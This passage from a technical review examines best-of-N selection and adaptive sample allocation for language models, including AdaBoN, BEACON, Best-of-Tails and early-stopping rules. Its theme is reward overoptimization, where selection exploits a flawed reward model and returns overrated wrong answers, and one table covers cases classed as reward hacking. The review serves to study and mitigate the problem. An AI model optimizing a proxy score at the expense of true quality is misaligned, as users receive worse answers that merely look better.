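AdaBoN's results were weakest for Qwen2.5 with ArmoRM, a pairing with long tails of bad responses that made an equal split close to optimal. Its median win rate was 0.54 on AlpacaEval and 0.49 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, AdaBoN beat the equal split in only 38% of batches.

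All of these win rates were computed with the reward model that AdaBoN was maximising. In the two-prompt example in the previous section, adaptive allocation raised the proxy reward by 1% whether true quality rose by 4% or fell by 3%, and a win rate of 0.58 is compatible with either outcome. The totals also add raw scores across prompts, so the prompts with the widest spreads have the most influence on which method wins. Each language model had three reward models available, so the two that did not select a response could have scored it as a partial check with little extra work.

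*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* has the same limitation, although a program can check the answers to its test problems. It tested Scaling-Law Guided search on 40 problems from the AMC mathematics competition and 60 from the harder AIME. The main results give the sum of the best scores over a benchmark's problems, but not how many answers were correct.

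On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, with 1,000 samples per problem, the search reached a total of 120.2 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1. The gains are 0.91 and 0.30 points per problem. Some other totals quoted for this benchmark are inconsistent with these. For example, the search supposedly scored 133.9 with the Llama model at 500 samples, which is higher than its total at 1,000.

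The larger gain in score came from the Llama model, which is much worse at these problems than the other language model. Park and colleagues found that it succeeded only 0.4% of the time on AIME problems, so on many of them the search may only have found a more convincing wrong answer. The search also scored higher than best-of-N when another Skywork model replaced the reward model, but the new model both guided the search and scored the results. The test therefore shows that the search can raise different scores, but it doesn't show whether either score tracks correctness.

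Damani and colleagues also used a reward model to measure gains on chat. According to Bae, their method used 0–10% fewer samples on the full set of prompts and 25–40% fewer on a subset that combined the prompts with the most and least variable scores. Large savings therefore depended on large differences in variance between prompts, and those differences could come from the quality of the responses or from scoring errors. On mathematics and code, Damani and colleagues counted correct answers, which measures real success. But the method also maximised correctness, so these results don't test a fallible reward model.

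### Accuracy and win rates with BEACON

Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with best-of-32 on 120 competition mathematics problems and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. A program checked the mathematics answers. For AlpacaEval, an automated judge compared each response with a reference response from GPT-4. The judge is separate from the reward model, though the two may share some preferences.

| Language model | Reward model | BEACON's samples, mathematics | Accuracy, BEACON | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Win rate, BEACON | Win rate, best-of-32 |
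|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nemotron | 15.8 | 32.8% | 33.4% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 16.1 | 32.0% | 31.0% | 22.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron | 6.5 | 54.0% | 55.2% | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Skywork | 7.0 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | Nemotron | 5.0 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | Skywork | 5.5 | 94.2% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |

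In the second row, BEACON was more accurate than best-of-32 with half the samples, even though its average reward was slightly lower. One would expect this if the last 16 samples mostly added overrated responses. But the difference in accuracy was one point, which on 120 problems is little more than one problem. With the Nemotron reward model, Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the standard errors were 1.3 points for best-of-32 and 1.6 for BEACON. If the errors with Skywork are similar, the standard error of the difference is about two points, twice the observed difference. Detecting a real one-point difference would take about 85 runs of each method.

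Best-of-32 did better in the other 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same prompts and models, but together they suggest that stopping early does make results slightly worse. In another of Wan and colleagues' tables, lowering the assumed cost of a sample raised the average number of samples from 4.1 to 28.4, and accuracy also rose at every step, from 47.8% to 54.2%. True reward therefore had no visible turnover point within 32 samples in this setting.

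Comparing BEACON with best-of-32 doesn't show whether samples went to the right prompts, because BEACON used fewer samples. Wan and colleagues also adjusted BEACON's sampling-cost parameter until its average number of samples matched a fixed N, and found that both accuracy and reward were higher with BEACON. This is the most direct evidence that an adaptive rule guided by a learned reward model can improve true quality with the same average number of samples. Part of the gain may come from stopping when an early sample happens to score well, which saves samples even when all prompts are alike. The result is also an average, so it could hide losses on the prompts that received the most samples.

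In another experiment, Wan and colleagues used BEACON to choose training examples for Qwen2.5-7B over seven rounds of preference training. BEACON led to similar accuracy on MATH-500 as a fixed 16 samples per prompt, while using fewer samples. However, they first adjusted the reward model's scores using the correct answers, doubling positive scores for right answers and halving them for wrong ones. A wrong answer then needed more than four times the original score of a right answer with a positive score to rank above it, so this experiment provides little evidence about how BEACON works with unadjusted scores.

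### Allocation can fail even with exact checking

Adaptive allocation can also perform poorly when there are no scoring errors. Bae replayed stored answers to mathematics and programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Bae compared several rules that give harder problems more attempts, an approach found in at least 13 of the 221 papers on allocating computation that Bae examined. Each rule used every problem's true success rate and had an average of 16 attempts per problem. The next table shows how much two of these rules gained over an equal split, as a share of the best possible gain.

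| Problems and language model | Average success rate per attempt | Best possible gain, points | Share achieved, target rule | Share achieved, tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
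| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

Park and colleagues proposed the target rule, which gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. A problem with a 20% success rate needs 14 attempts, and one with a 1.3% rate needs 229. In a hard set, most problems reach the cap, so the allocation is almost an equal split. The tiered rule sorts problems into thirds by difficulty and divides attempts between them in the ratio 21:30:45. On hard sets it does worse than an equal split, because the third that gets the most attempts includes many problems the model never solves.

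Rules based on marginal gain, such as AdaBoN's, can avoid this mistake if their estimates are good. When Bae estimated success rates from a similar model's past results, a marginal-gain rule raised the share of MATH problems solved by the two Pythia models by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points. On programming problems with Llama-3-70B, it changed the share by −1.1 to +0.1 points.

Bad estimates can reduce the share of problems solved even when a program checks every answer and sampling stops at the first correct one. In a test with newly generated answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, cycling through the unsolved problems in turn solved 91.0% of all problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Bae then tried Thompson Sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible success rate for each problem and attempts the one with the highest draw. When guided by a larger model's past results, it solved 4.2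 percentage points fewer because it withheld attempts from the few hard problems that remained.

The gain from such a policy depends mainly on how well its estimates rank the problems by difficulty. Bae added noise to the past results and found that Thompson Sampling's advantage disappeared when their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to 0.3 to 0.4. Difficulty ratings that strong language models made from the problem text alone had correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models and raised the share of problems solved by at most 1.7 points.

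A fall in accuracy under an adaptive rule is therefore not enough to show that the reward model caused it, because the rule may have given extra attempts to the wrong problems.

### When a reward model decides which answers pass

In another experiment, Bae used learned reward models to decide when to stop, then checked whether the accepted answers were correct. A problem left the pool once one of its answers reached a pass mark, as in Zuo and Zhu's method. Llama-3.1-8B solved each of the problems less than 30% of the time, and the budget averaged two attempts per problem. The next table gives results for a pass mark that lets through about 5% of wrong answers. The last column shows the gain from choosing problems by Thompson Sampling, guided by a larger Llama model's past results, instead of trying them in turn.

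| Problems | Checker | Solved | Accepted with a wrong answer | Gain from Thompson Sampling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Exact | 25.6% | 0% | +2.5 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen process reward model | 12.6% | 7.2% | +1.7 |
| MATH-500 | InternLM2, 7B | 2.1% | 8.2% | +0.9 |
| GPQA | Exact | 23.3% | 0% | −2.7 |
| GPQA | ArmoRM | 1.0% | 7.8% | −0.5 |
| GPQA | Qwen process reward model | 0.8% | 7.9% | 0.0 |

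On GPQA, 11% of the answers that ArmoRM accepted were correct, compared with 12% of all answers. Its highest scores were no better than chance at identifying correct answers, and sampling usually stopped on a wrong one. On MATH-500, 64% of the answers that the Qwen process reward model accepted were correct, compared with an overall success rate of 13%, and about two-thirds of the gain from Thompson Sampling remained. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to 3.5 points for the remaining gain.

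This experiment comes closest, among those described here, to an independent test of how a reward model's errors affect adaptive sampling. It shows that overrated answers can end sampling too soon, but it doesn't show whether wide spreads in scores cause samples to go to the wrong problems, because the order of attempts depended on another model's past results rather than on reward scores.

### How a replay could test the question

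None of these experiments tests whether adaptive allocation makes answers worse on the prompts to which it gives extra samples. Stored responses would make such a test cheap. The labelled responses that Yano and colleagues scored, for example, cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Replaying an allocation rule on data like this requires no new generation:

1. Group the problems into batches, keeping to one language model and one reward model at a time.
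2. Draw responses from each problem's pool, and run an equal split and an adaptive rule such as AdaBoN with the same total budget.
3. Record the number of samples each problem receives, the winner's score and whether the winner is correct.
4. Compare overall accuracy, then compare each problem's results under the two allocations, grouping problems by how many samples they gained or lost.

The last step compares each problem with itself because problems that receive more samples may be harder. A useful measure of overestimation is how often the highest-scoring answer is wrong when the batch contains a correct one. This happens only when a wrong answer outscores every correct one, so the arbitrary constant in each problem's scores doesn't affect it.

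Stored pools also make it possible to calculate how accuracy on each problem changes with N, without simulation noise. Sort the $n$ responses from the lowest score to the highest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If there are no tied scores, the accuracy of best-of-N is

$$A(N) = \sum_{i=N}^{n} c_i\, \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{n}{N}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ wins, which requires the other $N-1$ responses to come from the $i-1$ that score lower. Suppose the ten highest-scoring responses in a pool of 10,000 are wrong and the next 990 are correct. Doubling this problem's allocation from 120 samples to 240 would then lower its accuracy from 88.6% to 78.4%. The replay is still necessary because an adaptive rule uses some of the scores to choose $N$, and those scores also help determine the winner.

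Two further comparisons would help explain any loss. The first would keep the adaptive rule's sample counts but assign them at random to the problems in each batch. If the adaptive rule did worse than this random assignment, the loss would come partly from which problems it gave more samples, not only from dividing the samples unevenly. The second would replace the reward scores with exact correctness and use an allocation rule suited to right-or-wrong answers. This would measure how much accuracy the allocation loses when there are no scoring errors.

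Researchers could repeat the draws thousands of times, so the number of problems would be the main limit on precision. If the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, the average change would have a standard error of 0.9 points with 128 problems and 0.2 points with 2,878 independent problems. The standard error for the 2,878 pairs would be larger than 0.2 points because many of them share a problem.

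Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so human judges would have to compare the winning responses from the two allocations. If both allocations draw from the same sequence of responses, a prompt that goes from 120 samples to 240 will have the same winner about half the time. Judges would only need to compare the winners that differ, starting with the prompts whose allocation changed most.

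## Which rules for choosing among the samples limit the damage?

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response, so every extra sample raises the selection pressure. Several other rules choose differently from the same samples. Some of them keep true quality roughly steady as N grows, which helps most when the reward model is weak. When the reward model is accurate, they improve quality only a little or slightly reduce it. Most need some data on true quality to set their strength.

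### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks a response at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), response $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/T}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $T$ is a temperature. Near zero temperature this is ordinary best-of-N, and at very high temperatures the choice is completely random.

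On prompt A from the first section, response 1 has the highest score, but response 4 has the highest true reward. Best-of-4 always returns response 1, whose true reward is 0.50. At a temperature of 0.2, soft best-of-4 returns response 1 with probability 67% and response 4 with probability 25%, which raises the average true reward to 0.54. Choosing uniformly at random would give an average of 0.475.

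At a fixed temperature, the output approaches a fixed target distribution as N grows. In the target, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/T}$, which gives the highest average score possible at that KL divergence. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence between the target and the actual output is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2T}\right).$$

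By this bound, 14 samples are enough to come within 0.1 nats of the target at a temperature of 0.5, 366 at 0.2, and about 55,000 at 0.1. The guarantee covers only proxy reward. True reward also levels off as N grows, but it can do so at a low value if the target favours overrated responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses true reward as well and concludes that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

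Using one temperature for every prompt selects harder on prompts whose scores are more spread out. If a prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and N is large, the KL divergence from the language model is $\sigma^2/(2T^2)$. Doubling the spread therefore quadruples this divergence, even if the extra spread is all error. Replacing scores with percentiles removes this dependence on spread.

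*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A control model proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator with errors added on purpose scored them. The next table shows how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, over 60 tasks with ten runs each.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75, best temperature |
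|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without selection, the rate was 43.8%. The two larger gains are about 4 points, with a standard error of roughly 3 points, and each comes from the best of four temperatures, chosen after the results were known. Both soft results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with an error-free simulator. Part of the gain may therefore be luck, or the simulator's short-term score may be an imperfect guide to finishing the task even without errors. Soft selection needs no extra samples or scoring, so even a small gain would take little extra computation.

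### Tuning the strength on known true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues set the strength of selection using a sample of responses whose true reward is known, for instance from a more expensive reward model. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each score with its percentile $u$ and weights responses by $e^{su}$, where the strength $s$ is the inverse of a temperature. It then searches for the strength at which

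$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r_t(u),\, u\big) = 0,$$

with the covariance between true reward and percentile computed over the responses that the rule returns. Raising the strength shifts probability towards higher percentiles, which helps only while the higher-scoring responses among those returned are truly better. A similar equation gives the best N for ordinary best-of-N.

The calibration happens once, before deployment. If true reward falls and then rises, the covariance is zero at the worst setting as well as the best, so a developer should check whether the algorithm has found a maximum or a minimum. A single setting for all prompts reflects the average prompt, so it could still be too strong for prompts with unusually bad top scores.

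Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many samples. The winner's percentile then has density

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson is very close to exponential weighting. At the same average percentile, its KL divergence from the language model is at most 0.007 nats higher. It uses $\mu + 1$ samples on average and has only one parameter to tune, whereas soft best-of-N may need hundreds of samples to get this close to its target.

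In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy reward misleading among the top 5%. From about 50 samples, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a test with small trained reward models, soft selection reached the peak true reward and stayed there as N grew. Both tests used true rewards to tune the temperature, so the results show what soft selection can achieve with good calibration rather than with a guessed temperature.

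*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses known true rewards to weight several scorers against each other. Khattar and colleagues applied this idea to the two parts of their robot's score, safety and progress. On tasks chosen because best-of-N did badly on them, it raised safe completion under soft selection from 68% to 86%. Across 57 held-out tasks with the same simulator error, the rate rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and results got worse when the arm responded too weakly.

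### Limiting how much any response can gain

Exponential weights can favour a few responses enormously, by a factor of 22,000 in the reinforcement-learning example from the fourth section. Huang and colleagues use a linear weight instead, in a method they call inference-time pessimism:

$$w(r) = \max\left\{\frac{r - a}{\beta},\ 0\right\}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the selection favours high-scoring responses, and the threshold $a$ makes the weights average 1 over the language model's responses. These weights maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does.

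The method has three steps:

1. Draw N responses and calculate the threshold from their scores.
2. Go through the responses one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
3. If none is accepted, return one more random response.

For scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1 + 1/\beta$, however large N is, whereas the limit for best-of-N is N. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand is worthless but scores 1, best-of-1,000 returns a worthless response 63% of the time. Sampling with the linear weights at $\beta = 0.1$ would return one at most about 1.1% of the time. Drawing more samples only brings the output closer to the distribution these weights define. Huang and colleagues describe this as separating the amount of computation from the strength of the penalty.

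Their guarantee uses the coverage coefficient $C$ and the reward error $\varepsilon$ from the second section. If N is at least about $R_{\max}/\beta$, apart from constants and logarithms, then

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the regret from selecting too gently, and the third is the regret from trusting the scores too much. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ balances them and leaves a regret of about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only samples, their probabilities and their scores can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Even with the ideal N, the bound for best-of-N is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the bound is 0.24 for best-of-N and 0.12 for the linear weights. Reaching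 these bounds takes about 66 samples for best-of-N and about 130 for the linear weights, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

True reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer normally doesn't know.

In the Phi-3-Mini experiments from the second section, inference-time pessimism was more accurate than best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model. Apart from the gain on GSM8K with OASST, however, most differences were within the margins of error. On the MMLU questions with Gemma-RM, for example, pessimism improved accuracy by 14.3% over no selection and best-of-N improved it by 7.6%, but both figures had margins of error over five points. Huang and colleagues also chose the best $\beta$ in each case, which favours their method.

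A simpler way to limit the weights is to choose at random among the top-scoring responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* derives this top-quantile rule for a setting where success means how often one response beats another, and proves that the chi-squared method can do much worse there. If the rule keeps the top 14% of responses, no response can become more than about seven times as likely as it was before selection.

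In the example from the sixth section, each response's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. The next table compares the rules on percentile scores, with each rule's strength tuned for that 1% and plenty of samples for the last three rules. The other columns keep the same settings but change the percentage of top responses that are worthless.

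| Rule | Top 1% worthless | Top 5% worthless | None worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Exponential weights, strength 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Linear weights, starting at the 76th percentile | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Random choice from the top 14% | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Exponential weighting is no better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, but it isn't harmed by drawing far too many samples. The linear and top-quantile rules do better because they put less weight on the highest-scoring responses and more on the good responses just below them. All of these rules lose much of their quality if the fault is five times as common as expected.

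Gentle selection is a mistake when responses with higher scores are always better on average, as they are when errors are independent and normal. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the top eighth average only about 1.65. Choosing at random from the top eighth instead of taking the highest score would therefore give up about a third of the gain in true quality. The best rule depends on the kind of error, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

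### Best-of-Tails: a different rule for each prompt

Best-of-Tails, proposed by Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the selection rule to each prompt's scores. Their regret analysis depends on the weights $w$ through three quantities:

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{N\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\max w}\right) + \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \text{gain in proxy reward}.$$

The first term is the error from having only N samples. The second measures how much the weights can magnify the reward model's error, and it grows when a few responses get most of the weight. Making a rule more aggressive is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than it raises these two terms combined.

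To compare prompts, Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to a maximum of 1 and assume that the chance of scoring within $u$ of it is $u^{1/\kappa}$. They call a prompt heavy-tailed when $\kappa$ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, not that extreme scores are unusually common. The median score is 0.94 when $\kappa = 4$ and 0.16 when $\kappa = 0.25$.

On heavy-tailed prompts in this sense, linear weights have the better regret bound, because exponential weights can magnify errors without limit as the temperature approaches zero. On light-tailed prompts, high scores are rare and exponential weights are better at finding them. These results compare upper bounds on regret, so they don't prove that either rule has lower regret on a particular prompt. Aggressive selection also isn't worth much risk on heavy-tailed prompts, because most responses already score near the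 maximum and it can add very little to the score.

Best-of-Tails estimates $\kappa$ with the Hill estimator, a standard method for measuring tails. If $r_{(1)} \ge r_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the sorted scores, the estimate is

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}},$$

where $K$ is about $\sqrt N$. The rule then sets

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}, \qquad w(r) = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r}{T}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

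with $\kappa_0$ usually equal to the median estimate over all prompts. The weights become exponential as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and linear as it approaches 2.

Suppose the eleventh-highest score is 0.50 and the ten above it run from 0.51 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01. The estimate is then 0.12, which gives $\alpha = 1.54$ when $\kappa_0 = 0.1$. If the top score were 0.99 instead of 0.60, the estimate would rise to 0.49 and $\alpha$ to 1.83. One suspiciously high score therefore makes the rule more cautious, but so would a truly excellent response.

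The estimate also depends on the distance to the maximum score. Adding 0.2 to every score in the original example raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.21, although the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same. This is a weakness with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. With 1,024 samples and $K = 32$, the standard error is about 18% of $\kappa$, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

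In the experiments described in the second section, Best-of-Tails generally kept its true reward at large N, while the true reward of best-of-N and soft best-of-N declined. It did better than every other rule on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM, and about as well as linear weighting on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the same reward model. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The method needs no extra samples, but developers have to choose $T$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$.

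The comparison with inference-time pessimism is complicated because the linear weight in Best-of-Tails, $1 + r/T$, lacks the threshold that gives low-scoring responses zero weight in the method of Huang and colleagues. At $T = 0.01$, a value used in one of the tests, a score of 1 gets only about twice the weight of a score of 0.5. Linear weighting levelled off early in these experiments, and if Hsu and colleagues tested it without the threshold, that could be part of the reason.

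For future work, Hsu and colleagues suggest stopping early on light-tailed prompts and drawing more samples for heavy-tailed ones. This seems to conflict with their advice to be cautious on heavy-tailed prompts, since extra samples increase selection pressure under best-of-N. Careful selection could reconcile the two. With linear weights, extra samples improve the estimate of the tail and bring the output closer to its target without raising the limit on any response's weight.

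It is less clear that heavy-tailed prompts need the extra samples. Under the assumed distribution, going from 10 to 100 samples raises the expected best score by only 0.001 for the heavy-tailed prompt ($\kappa = 4$), but from 0.50 to 0.71 for the light-tailed one ($\kappa = 0.25$). If a marginal-gain rule such as AdaBoN's estimated these distributions correctly, it would therefore send most of the extra samples to the light-tailed prompt, which is the opposite of what Hsu and colleagues suggest.

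### Marking down unfamiliar responses

A rule that uses only the scores can't separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones. In the robot experiment, Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noise in the object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The extra candidates included more unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe.

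Yu and colleagues add a second source of information, which is how unusual a response looks to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network is accurate on responses like those it was trained on and less accurate on unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method, which they call caution, returns the response with the highest value of

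$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - H(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the reward model's representation, $P$ is the network's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training requires prompts and the language model's own responses, but no labels. At run time, the penalty costs about as much to compute as the reward score.

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on their three benchmarks with the OASST reward model. The next table gives accuracy with 512 samples.

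| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The gain on GSM8K is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 15.5%, because it compares the combined rule's best accuracy at any N with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. At large N, accuracy on GSM8K still fell 1.5 points from its peak with the penalty, compared with 7.7 points for the reward model alone.

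On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score and returning the most familiar response worked best. Much of the improvement there came from not following a bad reward model, so these results are weak evidence of how well the penalty would work with a good one.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that left out the required final answer line. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. A correct and properly formatted answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Accuracy on MATH-500 never exceeded 13.6% in these experiments, although Park and colleagues measured 23% for a smaller model from the same family. Many responses may therefore have failed because of their format, and a familiarity measure would help to avoid those.

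The penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. In a separate GSM8K test that varied the relative weight of the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 80.2% with a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation gave at most 74.9%. A more accurate predictor did not help, because it also predicted unusual responses well and so failed to flag them.

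Yu and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards. They argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it limits the weight of unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty can similarly count against an excellent response because it is unusual.

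### Using these rules after an adaptive allocator

No published experiment seems to have combined any of these rules with adaptive allocation. Several would work without changes once a scheme such as AdaBoN has drawn its samples.

| Selection rule | Works unchanged after AdaBoN? |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | Yes, but the best temperature can depend on the number of samples |
| Best-of-Poisson, or HedgeTune used to choose N | No, because they set the number of samples themselves |
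| Inference-time pessimism | Yes, if every prompt gets enough samples for the chosen $\beta$ |
| Random choice from a top quantile | Yes |
| Best-of-Tails | Yes, but the tail estimate is noisy on prompts with few samples |
| Familiarity penalty (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, because it scores each response separately |

The two-prompt example from the sixth section suggests how much such a combination could help. The reward model ranks responses to the narrow prompt perfectly, but the 1% of responses it ranks highest on the wide prompt are worthless. The next table gives the total true quality for 64 samples under an equal split and under one close to what AdaBoN's greedy procedure would choose.

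| Samples, narrow prompt | Samples, wide prompt | Best-of-N | Random choice from the top eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 24 | 40 | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The uneven split lowers total quality by 0.06 with best-of-N but makes almost no difference with a random choice from the top eighth. Both totals with the random choice are close to the 1.80 that best-of-N achieves with the ideal split. However, quality on the narrow prompt falls from 0.97 to 0.92 with 32 samples, because a random choice often misses a response that really is the best.

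The allocator would still divide the budget as if the user received the highest-scoring response. Under gentle selection, the eight extra samples on the wide prompt change the response's quality by only 0.003, so they are harmless but mostly wasted.

The rules are harder to combine with other adaptive schemes. A stopping rule ends sampling once one response scores high enough, but a softer selection rule might then return a different one. If its cutoff is an exact percentile, the stopping rule already acts as a top-quantile rule, because any response above the cutoff is equally likely to be returned. After Scaling-Law Guided search, most responses share one opening. If the reward model overrates everything that follows from that opening, reweighting those responses won't correct the error.

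## Can the allocation rule or the reward model be corrected?

Developers can limit how many samples a prompt receives or improve the scores that guide the allocation. Both approaches have helped in some experiments. But no published method reliably estimates how much of the spread in a prompt's scores comes from scoring error, and the allocation rule needs that estimate to send samples to the right prompts.

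### Stopping before incorrect answers take over

The crossover formula of Yano and colleagues gives the number of samples at which incorrect answers catch up with correct ones, but using it requires knowing which answers are correct. Their method, tail-tension early stopping, guesses this from the scores:

1. Draw 32 responses to the prompt and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
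3. Treat the part with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other part as the incorrect ones.
4. If the lower part has the wider spread, calculate the crossover.
5. If the number of samples has reached the crossover, stop and return the highest-scoring response. Otherwise draw another response and repeat from step 2 until the planned budget runs out.

Suppose the two parts' means differ by 1, as in the earlier examples of the crossover. Sampling stops at once if the lower part's standard deviation is larger by 0.4, but in practice never stops if it is larger by 0.2. With 16 responses in each part, each standard deviation would be uncertain by about 18% even if the labels were known, so the first estimates aren't precise enough to reliably tell these cases apart. The rule checks the stopping condition after every sample and stops the first time it holds, so chance errors tend to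 make it stop too early.

The next table gives accuracy with a planned budget of 8,192 samples. "Overoptimized" refers to the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, early stopping | Overoptimized, full budget | Overoptimized, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen AI, 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |
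| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen, 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |

On the overoptimized problems, accuracy at 32 samples was between 16% and 25%, and early stopping prevented 29% to 44% of the decline from that level. If Yano and colleagues identified these problems by their falling accuracy, any rule that stopped early on them would have looked good. On the other problems, stopping early can save samples but can't improve accuracy, and it sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. With the largest Skywork model and a budget of 1,024, early stopping lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

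A fairer comparison is with a smaller fixed N that uses the same average number of samples. Interpolating between the published results gives a rough estimate. At a budget of 1,024, early stopping was between 0.2 points worse and 0.1 points better than the smaller fixed N. At 8,192, it was 0.1 to 0.2 points better with the Skywork models and 0.8 points better with the Allen AI model.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule, tail-tension stopping, with the stopping rules of Kalayci and colleagues, requiring at least 32 samples in every case. At an average of 1,024 samples per problem, tail-tension stopping was 33.9% accurate, while the four versions of the older rules that used that many samples were 31.5% to 32.2% accurate.

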